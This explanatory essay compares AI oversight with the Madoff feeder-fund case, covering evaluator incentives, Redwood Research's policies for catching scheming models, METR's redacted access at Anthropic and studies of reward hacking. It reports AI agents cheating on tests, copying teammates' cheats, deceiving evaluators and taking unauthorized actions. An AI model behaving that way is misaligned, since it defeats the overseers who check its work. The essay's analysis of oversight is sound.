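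### Firms in the middle

AI developers usually charge for the amount of text their models process. Other companies build products on those models and charge their own customers. These resellers have incentives similar to a feeder fund's, because they earn more when customers use the product more and may lose sales by telling them how often the underlying model cheats.

But a reseller worried by one model's cheating rate can switch to another developer's model from the same table, whereas Fairfield had no other manager with Madoff's record to move its clients to. Switching is harder for a firm that has built its whole product around one model. Fairfield also charged clients for checking on Madoff, while most software companies don't promise to check the models they use. The comparison is closest for a reseller that advertises its vetting but does little of it.

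The firms that test AI have mixed incentives as well. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI, whose models scored best on cheating. These ties do not make the scores wrong, and Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, of attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan publishes detailed results but keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests.

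### Would a company withdraw a valuable model?

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to guard against AI systems working against their developers, has published arguments on both sides. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a policy called "catch-then-shut-down", under which a developer that catches a model trying to escape its control stops using it. The essay presents this as a policy developers might plausibly adopt, though it can look like an absurdly small thing to ask of them.

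Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* starts from the possibility that a developer might knowingly keep using a scheming model, one that secretly works against the developer's aims. The developer could do this even if it was unjustified, though it would plausibly spend a much larger share of its resources on reducing the danger.

We can use the cost-of-asking model, with the AI company as the manager, to judge when each outcome is likely. Suppose an AI system earns $2 billion a year and has a hidden fault. The fault has a 10% chance of coming out this year, which would cost the company $5 billion. If finding the fault meant withdrawing the system, the company would give up $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $500 million, so it would be better off financially not looking.

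But an AI company, unlike Madoff, can often fix its product by retraining the model or restricting what it may do. If the repaired model kept 80% of the income, finding the fault would cost only $400 million, and the company would do better to look. The calculation also implies that developers will look hardest for faults they expect to fix, and will be most tempted to neglect those they may not know how to remove, such as a lasting tendency to deceive.

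Companies have accepted delays. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can ask the company to delay a release until it has reduced the risks. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had used this power to delay releases.

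Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a series of incidents that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

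These delays are evidence that companies do not always put profit first, but neither company had to give up a product that was already earning money. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the November delay, so it does not show how Anthropic would respond to catching a model misbehaving. In August, UK evaluators had found agents powered by both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Both companies have since released new models, which could be a reasonable response if the repairs work, or the behavior Redwood Research worried about if they do not.

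Who makes the final decision inside a company also matters. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body separate from the board's committee. People can still ask questions when leaders have this power, but those with the most income at stake decide what to do about the answers.

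### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had more access to AI companies than any outsider had to Madoff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

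METR had already begun a large assessment at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, its evaluators held about 15 interviews at the company and together did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

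METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment it could redact any information that was not public, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

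Readers therefore have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, but they know how much. Investors who were reassured by the SEC's examinations of Madoff could not find out what the examiners had left out.

The access also produced a finding that Anthropic had not published. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already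 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research colleague spend six days on its premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, once to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs.

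OpenAI confirmed its involvement in the attack five days after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, whereas Fairfield could not get its custodian's questions answered in nine months. But OpenAI could not keep quiet, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

Some critics think this arrangement cannot work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit.

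METR takes no fees, so it has no income like Fairfield's to protect. But it could lose access, and that risk is the closest match to Madoff's hold over his clients. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators stood by their conclusions but wrote that their need for good relations with companies had affected the work. They had let participants withdraw without public disclosure, set a high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

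Publicity now gives METR some protection, because people would notice if Anthropic ended an arrangement it had announced. A silent exit would remove that protection because the public would not learn of it, just as other investors did not learn of quiet withdrawals from a feeder fund.

People can also take a respected name as a sign of approval when its owner does not intend this. Few of the people whose names reassured Madoff's investors warned against doing so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the move was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify from outside.

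### Testing, copying and real results

Researchers can give an AI system the same chance to cheat a thousand times and count how often it takes it, which nobody could have done with Madoff. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted detectable shortcuts in a well-known set of programming tasks so that a program could spot the cheating, without relying on human inspectors or AI judges, who can be unreliable. Repeated testing is probably the most useful difference from the Madoff case, because it doesn't depend on the system's description of its own behavior or on anyone's opinion of its maker.

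Repeating tests can mislead, however, if training has taught a model to do well on them, because more runs narrow the margin of error without correcting the flaw in the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that outsiders find it hard to tell whether this has happened. She added that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

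Using copies of an AI system to check one another's work helps less than it seems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

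Five agents that have seen each other's work may therefore be no better than five acquaintances who all relied on the same check of Madoff. A reviewer that has not seen the other agents' answers should be more independent, though it may still share their habits if it is a copy of the same model.

Many organizations examine AI systems, which helps most when they don't need the developer's permission. Anyone can download models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR has tested them without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Evaluators can also test the leading American models through ordinary paid services, as Gray Swan does, but they need the developer's help to see training records or internal use. If several evaluators depend on the same company for this evidence, they could all miss the same thing.

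AI systems do real work. A buyer can see an agent's program run, whereas Sentry's gains never existed. Paying for such a system can be sensible even if it sometimes cheats. But a good record on visible work can make people too confident about the parts they do not see, as Madoff's genuine market-making business did for his advisory accounts. Users can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the agent's reach and running them after it reports that the work is done.
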